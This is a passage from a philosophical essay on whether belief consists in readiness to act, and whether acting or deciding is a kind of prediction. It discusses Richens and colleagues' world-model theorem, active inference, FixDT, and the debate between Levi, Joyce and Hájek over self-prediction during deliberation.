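An opponent can answer that a monk who gave up his indifference might change his opinions too. Perhaps years of meditation have made him calm enough to judge the weather well, and wanting dry robes would make him anxious and pessimistic. What he would do if he wanted something would then be a poor guide to what he believes now. Philosophers know this problem from other dispositions, such as fragility. If a sorcerer would turn a glass to steel the moment anyone dropped it, the glass would not break if dropped, but it is still fragile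 now. A defender can likewise say that the monk has his disposition now, even if wanting something would change it. But to identify that disposition, she has to ask what he would do if he wanted dry robes *and* kept his present opinion about the rain. Because that question already refers to his opinion, using it to define the opinion would be circular.

Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, complains that philosophers now often dismiss accounts based on preference out of hand because of cases like the Zen monk, who has credences but no preferences. One way to defend those accounts borrows from Lewis's treatment of pain. Lewis thought a madman could be in pain without groaning or flinching, because he is in the state that makes most people groan and flinch. Similarly, the monk could have a credence of 0.9 in rain because he is in the kind of state that leads most people with that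 credence to take an umbrella.

This account covers the monk only because other members of his species want things and act. It doesn't cover the Weather Watchers, none of whom has ever acted. They are therefore a stronger objection than the monk to the view that belief is a readiness to act, although he is easier to imagine.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Savage's theorem can assign credences to an agent who is wrong about everything, since it requires only that her choices be consistent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume instead that an agent's choices succeed. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

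*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of the chance that a given action, taken in a given state, will lead to some other state. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the agent always knows which state it is in;
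- from any state, some series of actions could lead to any other;
- the chances never change;
- the agent does not choose at random.

An observer gives the agent goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's depth is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $(1 - \delta)$ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

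In the proof, an observer offers the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks, and each push has a 0.7 chance of opening it. The observer asks the robot either to press a red button and then have the door open at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than $r$ times. The door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so if $r$ is 6, the best robot presses blue. It has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so if $r$ is 7, the best robot presses red. From where the robot switches, the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, without seeing anyone push it.

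If $P$ is the true chance of some transition and $\hat{P}$ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that a transition's probability $P$ is 0.5 and that the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, so $\delta$ is 0.5. If the agent can do this for goals up to a depth of 101, the estimate of $P$ is within 0.1 of the true value. At a depth of 10,001, it is within 0.01. For rare transitions, the guarantee is much weaker relative to their probability. With the same $\delta$ and a depth of 101, the estimate for a transition with a probability of 0.01 could be off by about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

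Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action, an observer can't use its choices to put any useful limits on the probabilities of different outcomes. A robot that must get through one of two doors on the first push has to know which is more likely to open, but it would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.07 and 0.06.

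*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose at random, if the random ones have a failure rate below one half. The door example shows why this limit is needed. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between red and blue would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best robot, without knowing anything about how often the door opens.

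The theorem avoids the problem of Nora and Ines because the observer sets the goals. Each goal is either achieved or not, and success counts equally whatever state the robot ends up in, which amounts to assuming that its utilities are the same in every state. The observer must also already know that the robot is competent. Otherwise, he could not tell whether a robot that switched to red at $r = 3$ had learned about a different door or was bad at the task.

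For this reason the main theorem recovers the actual chances, rather than the agent's opinion of them. Richens and colleagues add that the same method would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted nearly as well as possible, judged by that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, and a sceptic about the agent's beliefs would want that proved.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say this explicitly, and add that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A huge table listing the right button for every goal and every value of $r$ would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out the chance that the door opens from the table, much as a botanist can work out past rainfall from tree rings even though the tree has no beliefs about the weather.

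### Constituting belief, revealing it and requiring it

Choices do not constitute belief in the sense that two agents who make all the same choices must have the same beliefs. Ines expects rain and Nora doesn't, yet they choose alike in every situation that the weather allows. A defender of the view can reply that they would choose differently in the case of the imaginary wheel, but she then has to count answers to impossible offers as readiness to act. If she also counts Ines's surprise at a dry afternoon as part of expecting rain, which seems right, her view is close to Schwitzgebel's.

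Choices are often excellent evidence of what an agent believes, but only to an observer who already knows a good deal about what the agent wants. Richens and colleagues set the agent's goals and check that it achieves them, so they can learn a great deal from its choices alone. An observer can't set the goals of the husband outside the operating theatre, and would do better to ask him what he believes.

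Acting well also requires something like belief, at least for an agent that can pursue many long goals. Such an agent needs predictive information, even if a sceptic would hesitate to call a table of button presses a set of beliefs. But the theorem shows that capable action depends on prediction, while claim (a) was the reverse, that nothing is a belief unless it bears on action. The theorem leaves open whether something could predict the weather well without ever acting on its predictions.

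## Whether action is itself a kind of prediction

According to the theorem about capable agents, acting well depends on predicting well. A bolder view is that acting is predicting. The two players discussed earlier both say they are going to lose, one because she has looked at her opponent's record and the other because she has decided to throw her match. Hieronymi observes that they end up with what is in some sense the same view of the future. Perhaps the player who throws her match has also made a forecast, an unusual one that makes itself true. Deciding would then be one way of predicting, and "it only predicts" would no longer be a criticism.

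### The shopper and the detective

Most philosophers who resist this view start from an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists are "butter, eggs, bread" but the man actually bought margarine instead of butter, the detective has made a mistake in his list and can correct it by crossing out "butter". The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, not in his list, so changing the list would not correct it.

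Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, although Anscombe did not use the phrase. The detective's list ought to match what the shopper buys, just as a belief about the weather ought to match the weather. The shopper, however, ought to buy what is on the shopping list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Anscombe used the shopper's list as a model of practical thought, which includes the knowledge people have, without watching themselves, of what they are doing on purpose.

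Anscombe defined "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as what she called estimates of the future. In that sense, "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going for a walk" are both predictions, though evidence would justify the first and reasons for walking would justify the second. Deciding trivially involves predicting under this definition, so the interesting claim is that an intention is an estimate, meaning a view of what is likely to happen.

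### Expectations that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman gave the best-known defence of something close to the claim that action is a kind of prediction. He defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that a person has because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as having both these features (quoted in Holton 2009, *Velleman on Intention*).

The desire requirement is meant to exclude cases like insomnia. A man may expect to lie awake, and know that this expectation is keeping him awake, without intending to lie awake. He would more plausibly intend it if he had come to expect it because he wanted to stay awake.

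Velleman explained how an expectation could move someone through another desire, the desire to understand what one is doing. Suppose a woman expects to walk to the post office. She would be puzzled if she found herself walking to the pub instead, so her desire to understand what she is doing gives her extra motivation to walk to the post office. She can count on this motivation when she forms the expectation.

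As a result, her evidence doesn't determine what she should expect. If someone asks what she is having for lunch, she can say soup or a sandwich, and she will be right either way. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, says she can correctly affirm either of two claims that can't both be true. Velleman thought this explained much of what people mean when they say their future is open.

Rae Langton doubted whether anyone could form a belief like this. If a box contained a card that had whatever colour you believed it had, you would know that any belief about the colour would be true, but this would not help you form one. Langton also doubted whether it would be right to form such a belief, since the believer seems to treat her belief as the shopper treats his list.

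Lunch is an easier case than the card because there are reasons to have soup, such as the cold weather and the soup already in the fridge. These are reasons to act, like the player's sore shoulder, so her expectation is settled by the same kind of reasons that would ordinarily settle a decision.

Marušić and Schwenkler build their own theory around this point. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler gives the example of being asked whether he will speak at a conference next February. He considers the location, the topic and his family's plans, not his past record of attending conferences. When he concludes "so I'll go", the same words express his intention and his belief. He then books a hotel in that city, which makes sense only if he thinks he will be there. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that an intention is a belief that rests on practical reasoning. It doesn't have to reflect evidence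 about what will happen anyway, because the person means to make it true.

If they are right, the player who throws her match believes she will lose, just as the other player does. But she hasn't predicted it, because her belief isn't based on evidence about what is likely.

It is also not enough for an expectation to make itself true. In Schwenkler's example, a gambler has paid a boxer, Maggie, to go down in the third round. Suppose she expects to go down but would not have the nerve to take a fall. Thinking about the bribe makes her so anxious that she fights badly, and her opponent knocks her down in the third. Her wish for the money led her to expect to go down, and her expectation brought it about, but she did not throw the fight. Schwenkler therefore requires that her thought about what she will do, and why, produce the result non-accidentally. This is reasonable, but it relies on the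 difference between doing something for a reason and merely being caused to do it, which the appeal to self-fulfilling expectations was supposed to explain.

### How an expectation might raise an arm

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, extends the idea to every movement. It starts from the claim that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and tries to keep the errors small, either by changing the prediction, as the detective changes his list, or by moving the body so that the sensations change.

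Suppose a woman whose arm is resting on a table raises it. On this theory:

1. Her brain predicts the sensations she would have from her muscles and joints if her arm were in the air.
2. The sensations that arrive are those of an arm on a table, so there is a mismatch.
3. The mismatch would normally correct the prediction, but her brain briefly gives those sensations less weight.
4. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where reflexes contract her muscles for as long as the sensations differ from it.
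5. Her arm rises until the two agree.

The theory has no separate command to the muscles. The quantity that her brain minimises is called free energy:

$$F = D_{KL}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\,\big] - \ln p(o)$$

Here $o$ is what she senses, $s$ is the position of her arm, $p$ is her brain's model of how likely each combination of position and sensation is, and $q$ is its current estimate of the position. The first term measures how far that estimate is from the one the model supports, given what she senses. $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is 0 when they are the same. Perception reduces this term by improving the estimate. The second term, $-\ln p(o)$, is called surprise, and it is large when her sensation is improbable under the model. Improving the estimate can't reduce surprise, but moving can, by changing what she senses.

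Suppose her model assigns a probability of 0.9 to feeling her arm raised and 0.1 to feeling it at rest, and that these feelings always match her arm's actual position. Once she has registered what she feels, the first term is 0. While the arm rests, $F$ is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. If she raises it, $F$ falls to $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$.

Her model gives the raised arm a probability of 0.9 because she wants to raise it, not because the evidence supports it. If her arm had been on the table for ten minutes, a good forecaster would have expected to keep feeling it there. Active inference represents preferences this way, as observations that the agent expects.

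Wanting and expecting come apart again when the theory explains how she chooses between plans. It then compares two sets of probabilities. Let $Q(o)$ be the probability that she will have sensation $o$ if she follows a certain plan, and $P(o)$ the probability that encodes her preferences. She should choose the plan with the lowest value of

$$G = \sum_o Q(o)\,\ln\frac{Q(o)}{P(o)} + \text{ambiguity}$$

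The sum, called risk, measures how far the results she predicts are from the ones she prefers. Ambiguity, which is 0 in this example, is how unsure she would be of her sensations even if she knew the position of her arm. If a plan to raise her arm has a 95 per cent chance of success, its risk is about 0.02. She chooses it over a plan to rest, which has a risk of about 1.99 if it has a 95 per cent chance of leaving her arm where it is.

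$Q$ is an ordinary forecast, and she should revise it if she learns that her arm is numb. $P$ is a probability distribution only in that its numbers are never negative and add up to 1. News about her arm gives her no reason to revise $P$, any more than an empty shelf gives the shopper a reason to stop wanting butter. Active inference may well be right about how nerves control muscles, but it treats desires as a special class of expectations and doesn't show that an agent could do without desires.

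### Going to the beach

An agent who relied on ordinary expectations, and chose between them by their accuracy, would sometimes be unable to choose. Suppose a man will go to the beach this evening if he expects to go, and will stay at home if he expects to stay. If his credence in going is 1, he goes, and his Brier penalty is $(1-1)^2 = 0$. If his credence is 0, he stays, and his penalty is $(0-0)^2 = 0$. Both credences are perfectly accurate, so their accuracy gives him no reason to prefer either.

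*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, an essay on this example, argues that such beliefs are not special. A tsunami might wash away the sand, or the man might catch a cold, and his belief would then be false, as any other belief can be. The essay also argues that people normally decide first and believe that they will go *because* they have decided. Most people would surely describe it that way, though Velleman would reply that the decision and the belief are the same thing.

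The tsunami makes things worse for anyone who relies on accuracy. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something will close the beach. If the man is set on going, his best credence that he will spend the evening there is 0.95, with an expected penalty of

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.95)^2 + 0.05 \times (0 - 0.95)^2 = 0.0475$$

If he is set on staying at home, he can expect a penalty of 0. Someone who cared only about accuracy would stay at home every evening, because home is more predictable. Critics of active inference similarly object that an agent trying to avoid surprise should shut itself in a dark room. The usual reply is that people don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms and would be surprised to find themselves there, but this expectation again functions as a preference.

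Abram Demski's *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", explicitly adds the preference. It draws on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and several others. The agent begins with a view of how the world would respond to each credence it might have. Let $g(c)$ be the probability that the man will spend the evening on the beach if his credence that he will do so is $c$. Demski requires two things of his credence:

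- It must not refute itself, so $c = g(c)$. Such a credence is called a fixed point.
- Among the fixed points, it must be the one with the highest expected utility.

In this example, 0 and 0.95 are both fixed points. If an evening on the beach is worth 10 to him, an evening at home 4 and a wasted trip 0, then

$$EU(\text{expect to go}) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0 = 9.5, \qquad EU(\text{expect to stay}) = 4$$

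so he should expect to go, and then he will go.

For some propositions, no credence is correct. If a statement is true exactly when an agent's credence in it is below 1/2, then any credence below 1/2 is too low and any other credence is too high. Demski avoids this problem by requiring $g$ to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point.

FixDT doesn't need a list of possible acts. If someone wires a robot's motor to the robot's credence that the motor is on, the robot starts the motor by settling on a high credence. Demski adds that typing a word would be the same kind of thing as a general's choosing where to station troops, since fingers and troops both respond to what someone expects of them. But the theory doesn't reduce decision to prediction, because requiring accurate credences only narrows the options, and the agent uses its utilities to choose among those that remain.

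Demski's main worry is about learning. An agent sees what happens when it has a certain credence, but not what would have happened if it had had another. A man who is convinced that he will never get to the beach stays at home every evening, so his prediction is always right. He could not learn from this record that he was free to go.

Demski considers a solution from active inference, biasing expectations towards good outcomes. He imagines a news network whose reports about failing banks can start bank runs. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps growing. The executives tell the reporters to lower their figures by 10 per cent. But viewers can work this out and correct for it, and the deliberately lowered figures are no longer the reporters' estimates of anything. Alternatively,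 the bias could go into the robot's motor, which would shift the robot's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. Demski points out that the motor would then be choosing the best act, as in ordinary decision theory.

### Drives in place of utilities

Richard Ngo has tried to do without a separate utility function by modelling agents as webs of beliefs. In his example, a runner thinks she has a 0.36 chance of winning next month's race if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, so her credence that she will win should be

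$$0.25 \times 0.36 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.12$$

Following active inference, she might represent winning as a goal by fixing her credence that she will win at a higher number, say 0.28. Her credences are consistent again if her credence that she will train rises to 0.75. Since she will train if she expects to, this rise helps her win.

Ngo finds two faults with this. First, if she wants to win, she should be certain to train, and 0.75 is just a by-product of her initial credences. Second, if she fixes her credence in winning at 0.5, no amount of training will make her credences consistent, so she has to start believing false things about how much training helps.

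He suggests replacing fixed goals with *drives*, forces that raise her credences in things she would welcome. Evidence keeps most of her other credences from moving much. For example, her past races keep her estimate near 0.36. But nothing constrains her credence that she will train, because any value would make itself true. The drives therefore raise it to nearly 1. In a fully rational agent, the drives would be weak enough to affect only the credences that the evidence left open.

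Ngo's model explains some familiar weaknesses. A runner can think training is a good idea and still stay in bed, because she doesn't believe she is the sort of person who acts on good ideas. If her drives are fairly strong, they will also make her a little too optimistic about the race, as many runners are.

Still, a drive is not a prediction. If the runner had a strong drive towards a quiet month and none towards winning, she would have a credence near 0 that she will train, even with the same evidence. Ngo suggests that one might define an agent's utility function by what it would choose as its drives became arbitrarily weak. He isn't sure that such a web would always reach the best of its self-fulfilling beliefs, and it might get stuck like the man who never goes to the beach.

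### Predicting and investing

*Believing In* (Anna Salamon, 2024) separates expectation from intention. Salamon once asked volunteers at a workshop to write down something they believed. She was hoping for predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She first thought this was muddled thinking, but later decided that English speakers use "believe" for two useful things. One is predicting, which is like betting on something the bettor doesn't influence. The other is believing *in* something, which is more like backing a project on Kickstarter, where the backing helps the project to happen.

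Prediction and action obey different rules. Whether one should invest in a project depends a great deal on how good it would be, whereas the chance of snow tomorrow doesn't depend on how nice snow would be. Salamon's example is Bob, who is putting everything he has into a new bakery and would not be very surprised if it failed. Suppose he gives it a 40 per cent chance of success, and assigns success a utility of 100 and failure a utility of −30. Opening it has an expected utility of $0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 30 = 22$, so he is right to go ahead although he expects it to fail.

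Salamon holds that a person can "believe in" an outcome and predict it well at the same time. When she has a difficult email to write, she may "believe in" finishing it in three hours while predicting that it will take longer. She uses the target to decide how long to spend looking for a word, and an honest estimate of ten hours would be less useful for that. She says she learned to separate the two by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying as hard as she could to win while knowing she probably would not.

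Salamon answers the suspicion that this is just self-deception with a test for the head of a small business who is looking for investors. If he believes in the business in her sense, his enthusiasm should still persuade them once they can see how he arrived at it, whereas deceptive enthusiasm should stop persuading them.

Salamon sometimes describes believing in a project as a prediction that investing in it will pay off, but she rightly adds that it is also a choice. Two of Bob's friends might agree that the bakery would repay a loan, and only one of them might lend him the money.

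### Doubtful intentions and expected failings

If an intention were an expectation of success, nobody could intend to do something while doubting that she would do it. Michael Bratman offered two apparent counterexamples. In one, a woman intends to stop at a bookshop on her way home but knows she is absent-minded and may cycle straight past. In the other, someone intends to move a fallen tree but isn't sure she is strong enough.

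Velleman has an answer to the case of the tree. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, he uses "intention" for what a person has decided on, not for the goal she is acting for. The woman has decided to push the tree and has no doubt that she will. Moving it is only her goal. This answer doesn't work for the bookshop, because the cyclist has decided to stop there but doubts that she will.

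Schwenkler replies that intentions often contain unspoken conditions. The cyclist doesn't intend to stop at the bookshop if her house is on fire, so perhaps she believes only that she will stop unless something like that happens. This is plausible for fires, but to cover her absent-mindedness, the condition has to include "unless I forget". In the essay on the beach, an imaginary opponent keeps adding exceptions for things like tsunamis, colds and not feeling like it, until he believes only that he will go unless he doesn't, which is true whatever he does.

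Replacing full belief with a credence of, say, 0.6 that she will stop doesn't distinguish the cyclist's intention from her sister's indecision. FixDT allows the cyclist this credence, since 0.6 may be the best fixed point that her memory permits, but her sister could have the same credence because she is still undecided about stopping. If both rode straight home, only the cyclist would have failed to do what she meant to. Only the cyclist has a reason to tie a ribbon to her handlebars. Holton suggests that there may be partial intentions to go with partial beliefs, but someone who ties on a ribbon so that she won't forget to stop fully intends to stop.

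Someone who decides to give up smoking is in a similar position, with more at stake. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, asks what she should believe about her future, given her evidence that quitting is hard. If she thinks she will probably smoke again, her decision can look half-hearted. Marušić answers that she may believe she will succeed, because of her reasons for quitting, even if the evidence is against it. But if she were sure she would never smoke again, she would have no reason to keep cigarettes out of the house. Salamon's account seems better here, because it lets her try her hardest to quit and also prepare for a relapse.

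People also expect to do things that they don't intend. The cyclist may be nearly sure that she will forget the bookshop, and Schwenkler, borrowing Anscombe's phrase, calls this an estimate of her chances. Velleman can say that her expectation doesn't make her forget and that she doesn't want it to come true. But suppose an insomniac has learned that he falls asleep whenever he confidently expects to. He wants to sleep, so he gets himself to expect it, and he falls asleep. His expectation meets every condition in Velleman's definition, and on FixDT it is no different from the expectation that leads someone to go to the beach. Yet falling asleep is something that happens to him. He may have made himself expect it on purpose, but that is a different act and needs its own intention.

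Anscombe's example of an expected failing is St Peter. Jesus had told Peter that he would deny knowing him. Peter could have believed this because Jesus said it, and still have been determined not to do it. When he did deny Jesus, the prediction was correct, and a detective who had written it down would have had nothing to correct, but Peter still wept because the mistake was in what he had done.

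## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that while someone is deciding what to do, a credence about what they will choose can play no part in their deliberation. Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". For example, some hours before St Peter denied knowing Jesus, he heard a prediction that he would. On Levi and Spohn's view, while Peter was deciding how to answer his questioners, a credence that he would lie to them could have played no part in his deliberation.

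If they are right, people cannot predict a choice while making it. Velleman's proposal that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation could then hardly be true, at least in the ordinary sense of "expectation". Claim (d), that prediction alone supplies no commitment, would have a simple explanation, because people would have to stop predicting what they will do in order to decide it. There would also be a problem for Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives agents credences about their own acts.

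The thesis covers only act credences, which are an agent's credences about which of her current options she will take. Levi allowed that people can predict each other's choices and their own later choices.

### A bet on one's own choice

The main argument is about betting. Suppose a woman is choosing between a swim (A), which is worth 10 to her, and a nap (B), which is worth 8. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if she swims, at a price of $P$. She now has four options:

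| | Swim | Nap |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | $11 - P$ | $8 - P$ |
| Refuse it | $10$ | $8$ |

At any price below 1, she does best to buy the bet and swim, because she can make the bet win by doing what she would rather do anyway. The price she will pay therefore doesn't measure a credence, as it normally would. Someone who would pay up to 0.7 for a bet that pays 1 normally has a credence of 0.7 that she will win it, and by that standard this woman would be certain that she will swim.

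Bets on the nap give odder results. If a bet pays $S$ when she naps, buying it at price $P$ and napping is worth $8 + S - P$ to her, and swimming without it is worth 10, so she should pay anything up to $S - 2$. She would pay up to 8 for a bet that pays 10, which suggests a credence of 0.8 that she will nap, but only up to 2 for a bet that pays 4, which suggests a credence of 0.5. She would also pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 10 if she swims, which suggests a credence of 1 that she will swim. Her prices depend on the size of the prize and on how much she prefers swimming. They would make no sense as credences, because she can do only one of the two acts and the credences would add up to more than 1.

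This is awkward for anyone who, like Ramsey, defines credence by the gambles a person would accept. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) compares his method to a bank of switches that the agent can set as she likes. The settings reveal her credences about the rest of the world, but they can't reveal a credence about how she will set a switch. Ramsey seems to have seen this, since he wrote in 1929 that whether one will do what one is deliberating about is not "an intellectual problem". He added that people can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about their later conduct, but only by treating their future selves as separate from themselves.

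If the woman's credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will swim. Levi held that she then no longer regards the nap as a serious possibility, so she has only one option left and the rule "choose the best option" has nothing to exclude. The same would be true whenever a rational person preferred one option to the others, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an option. He preferred to say that she should have no credence about which option she will take.

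### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn also argued that act credences don't help anyone choose. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with someone who is wondering whether to get up and thinks she will probably stay in bed. If she takes this as a reason to get up and is convinced by it, she is no longer likely to stay in bed, so she no longer has that reason. The prediction isn't a reason to stay in bed either, because she can make it false by getting up.

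Expected utilities don't require act credences either. The utility of a swim is calculated on the supposition that she swims, so it is 10 whether her credence that she will swim is 0.1 or 0.9.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) corrected how a critic, Wlodek Rabinowicz, had stated the thesis. Rabinowicz had distinguished a weak form, that people give none of their options a probability of 0 or 1 while choosing, from a strong form, that they give their options no probabilities at all. Levi accepted the strong form but replaced the weak one with the claim that people must regard each option as a serious possibility. The difference mattered to him because he thought something with a probability of 0 could still happen. For example, a fair coin tossed forever might land tails every time.

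He also denied having said that act credences are incoherent. Someone could have them while deliberating, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in the decision. He had always meant the betting argument to assume that credences equal betting rates.

These are large concessions. If act credences are merely useless, the thesis is that people shouldn't have them or don't need them, not that they can't have them. Uselessness in choosing is also a weak objection to a belief unless beliefs exist to help us choose. A Weather Watcher can't use its expectation of rain to choose anything, but it still seems to expect rain. Levi was a pragmatist who thought that credences are for helping to evaluate options, even in theoretical inquiry. Someone who doesn't share that view can accept his argument and keep her act credences.

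### Three critics

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz rejected the assumption about betting rates. If offering someone a bet on an event would change its probability, the price she would pay is a poor guide to how likely she thought the event was before the offer, but she may still have had a view. For example, an insomniac who stood to win a fortune by falling asleep might lie awake worrying about the money. His betting behaviour would be poor evidence of how likely he had previously thought he was to fall asleep.

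Rabinowicz also objected that the woman might be willing to swim and bet as a package, but be wary of the bet if she had any doubt that she would swim. Levi answered that the package is one of her options, so she should be sure she will carry it out if she chooses it. This answer is fair if she is standing at the edge of the pool. If the pool is an hour away, she might well have doubts, but then her swim depends partly on later choices, which the thesis doesn't cover.

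James Joyce defended act credences without appealing to bets, as he had done in his accuracy argument for coherent credences. He held that act credences are hard to measure but not incoherent. He agreed with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thought that beliefs about one's own choices are part of being an agent. On his account, the woman starts out equally confident that she will decide on the swim and that she will decide on the nap. As the swim comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her growing confidence would be wishful thinking if such beliefs didn't make themselves true.

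Joyce also argued that to see herself as free, she must believe that deciding to swim will cause her to swim. Liu and Price point out that this is a belief about what will happen *if* she decides to swim, which she can hold without any view of how likely she is to decide that way. So Joyce's case rests mainly on his account of deliberation.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek attacked the thesis more broadly. A diner choosing between red and white wine can surely judge that he is more likely to have the red than a shot of petrol. Gaps in his credences about his own choices would also create gaps in his credences about other things. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot assign a credence to his going to Iraq, he cannot assign one to her worrying.

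Hájek replies to Levi that being certain one won't do something is different from being unable to do it. A diner who has settled on the red wine can still order the white. Even someone certain that she would choose the best option might have to deliberate to find out which it was. This seems right, and it removes the threat to principles of choice. The woman can be sure that she won't nap because she can see that the swim is better, and she has then already applied the principle that she should choose the better option.

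### How much of the dispute is about words

Hájek finds it strange that a diner's credences should vanish when he starts deliberating and return when he finishes. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now walking round the garden thinking about new evidence. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. One could say that she has no credence for the moment, or that she still has the old one but isn't relying on it, and the choice matters little.

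Marple's gap exists only because thinking takes time. Liu and Price think the gap in deliberation has a deeper source. They draw on Moran's observation that a person who is asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question, she can charge him for the toast. His answer to the second is only a forecast. If she asked instead whether he expected to order toast *this* morning, he could only treat it as the first question.

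Much of the disagreement between Joyce and Levi looks verbal. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, so for him making up one's mind is a way of predicting what one will do. Levi uses "prediction" for views based on evidence. Levi would not deny that people form intentions, and Joyce accepts that a person deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

But in their paper on Ramsey and Joyce, Liu and Price claim that she *must* ignore this evidence, not just that she may. They think she cannot keep it in view while deliberating. Hájek would still disagree, so their reconciliation of the two sides is less complete than it sounds.

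### Odds on a marathon

Replying to Hájek in *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova argues that wine is too easy a case. Her main example, from Marušić, is a woman who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. Like the smoker who decides to quit, she seems forced to choose between believing against her evidence and making a half-hearted resolution. A woman who is considering a career in philosophy and knows how many women leave it seems to face the same choice.

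Vavova compares this runner with one who always keeps her resolutions but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But only the first runner can improve her chances by deciding to, so she would be mistaken to think of her training as a lottery, and doing so might ensure that she failed. Vavova concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction. A runner should use her record to see how hard the training will be and what help she needs, just as a smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail should not try in a stressful month.

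This is better advice than ignoring the evidence, and it leaves no gaps in anyone's credences. It is less clear what the runner's credence should be. Vavova suggests that it might be higher than 0.3, because the training is up to her, or 0.3 but less firmly held. The first suggestion is doubtful, because her past resolutions were up to her too, and she kept only 30 per cent of them. If she bought a 50 pence ticket each time she made a resolution, and the ticket paid £1 if she kept the resolution, she would lose 20 pence per ticket on average.

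Vavova's thesis, unlike Spohn and Levi's, also concerns decisions the agent will make later. Whether the runner gets to the starting line depends on hundreds of later decisions to go out in the rain, which Levi would have let her predict.

### Certain but undecided

Most of these examples involve doubt or failure. Hieronymi begins instead with what she calls the happy cases, in which people confidently predict that they will do what they think they should. Someone may be certain that she will marry her partner, for the same reasons that her best friend is certain of it. A witness may agree to testify partly because she is sure she won't lose her nerve.

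An opponent can say that the bride is certain only because she has already decided, and that the witness is predicting a later choice. Hieronymi answers this objection with a case in which the prediction doesn't come from the person's own view of her reasons. A woman is considering adopting a child. Her therapist, who knows her well, is confident that she will, and the woman trusts the therapist and believes it too. But the decision is momentous, and she hasn't made it yet. As she gradually comes to see the reasons for adopting, she can remain confident in the prediction and, if anything, has more reason to think the therapist was right.

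In a stranger example, the neuroscientists with the brain chip charge a small fee to guarantee that their client will decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she looks at the weather and decides to stay on the couch with her coffee. She still expects the neuroscientists to change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks she may as well go.

These cases are puzzling if deciding requires an open future and a certain future is closed. Hieronymi replies that a choice requires only that the future *depend* on it. Someone with a gene that gives her a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness, whatever she does, has an uncertain future but nothing to decide about it. The woman who will adopt is certain of the outcome, but it depends on her decision, so it would be foolish of her to wait for it to happen.

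Defenders of the crowding-out thesis could say that the woman switches between deliberating and predicting, and never does both at once. That may be true of her conscious thoughts. But as Hájek notes, people don't have to be thinking about a credence to have it. If a friend interrupted her deliberating to ask whether to buy a cot, she could say yes without changing her frame of mind.

The adoption case is also a problem for Joyce. On his account, someone who is certain what she will decide has decided, but this woman is certain and hasn't. Joyce could say that her certainty has the wrong source, since it comes from the therapist and not from her own view of what would be best. That reply is reasonable, but it means that whether she has decided depends on her reasons rather than her certainty.

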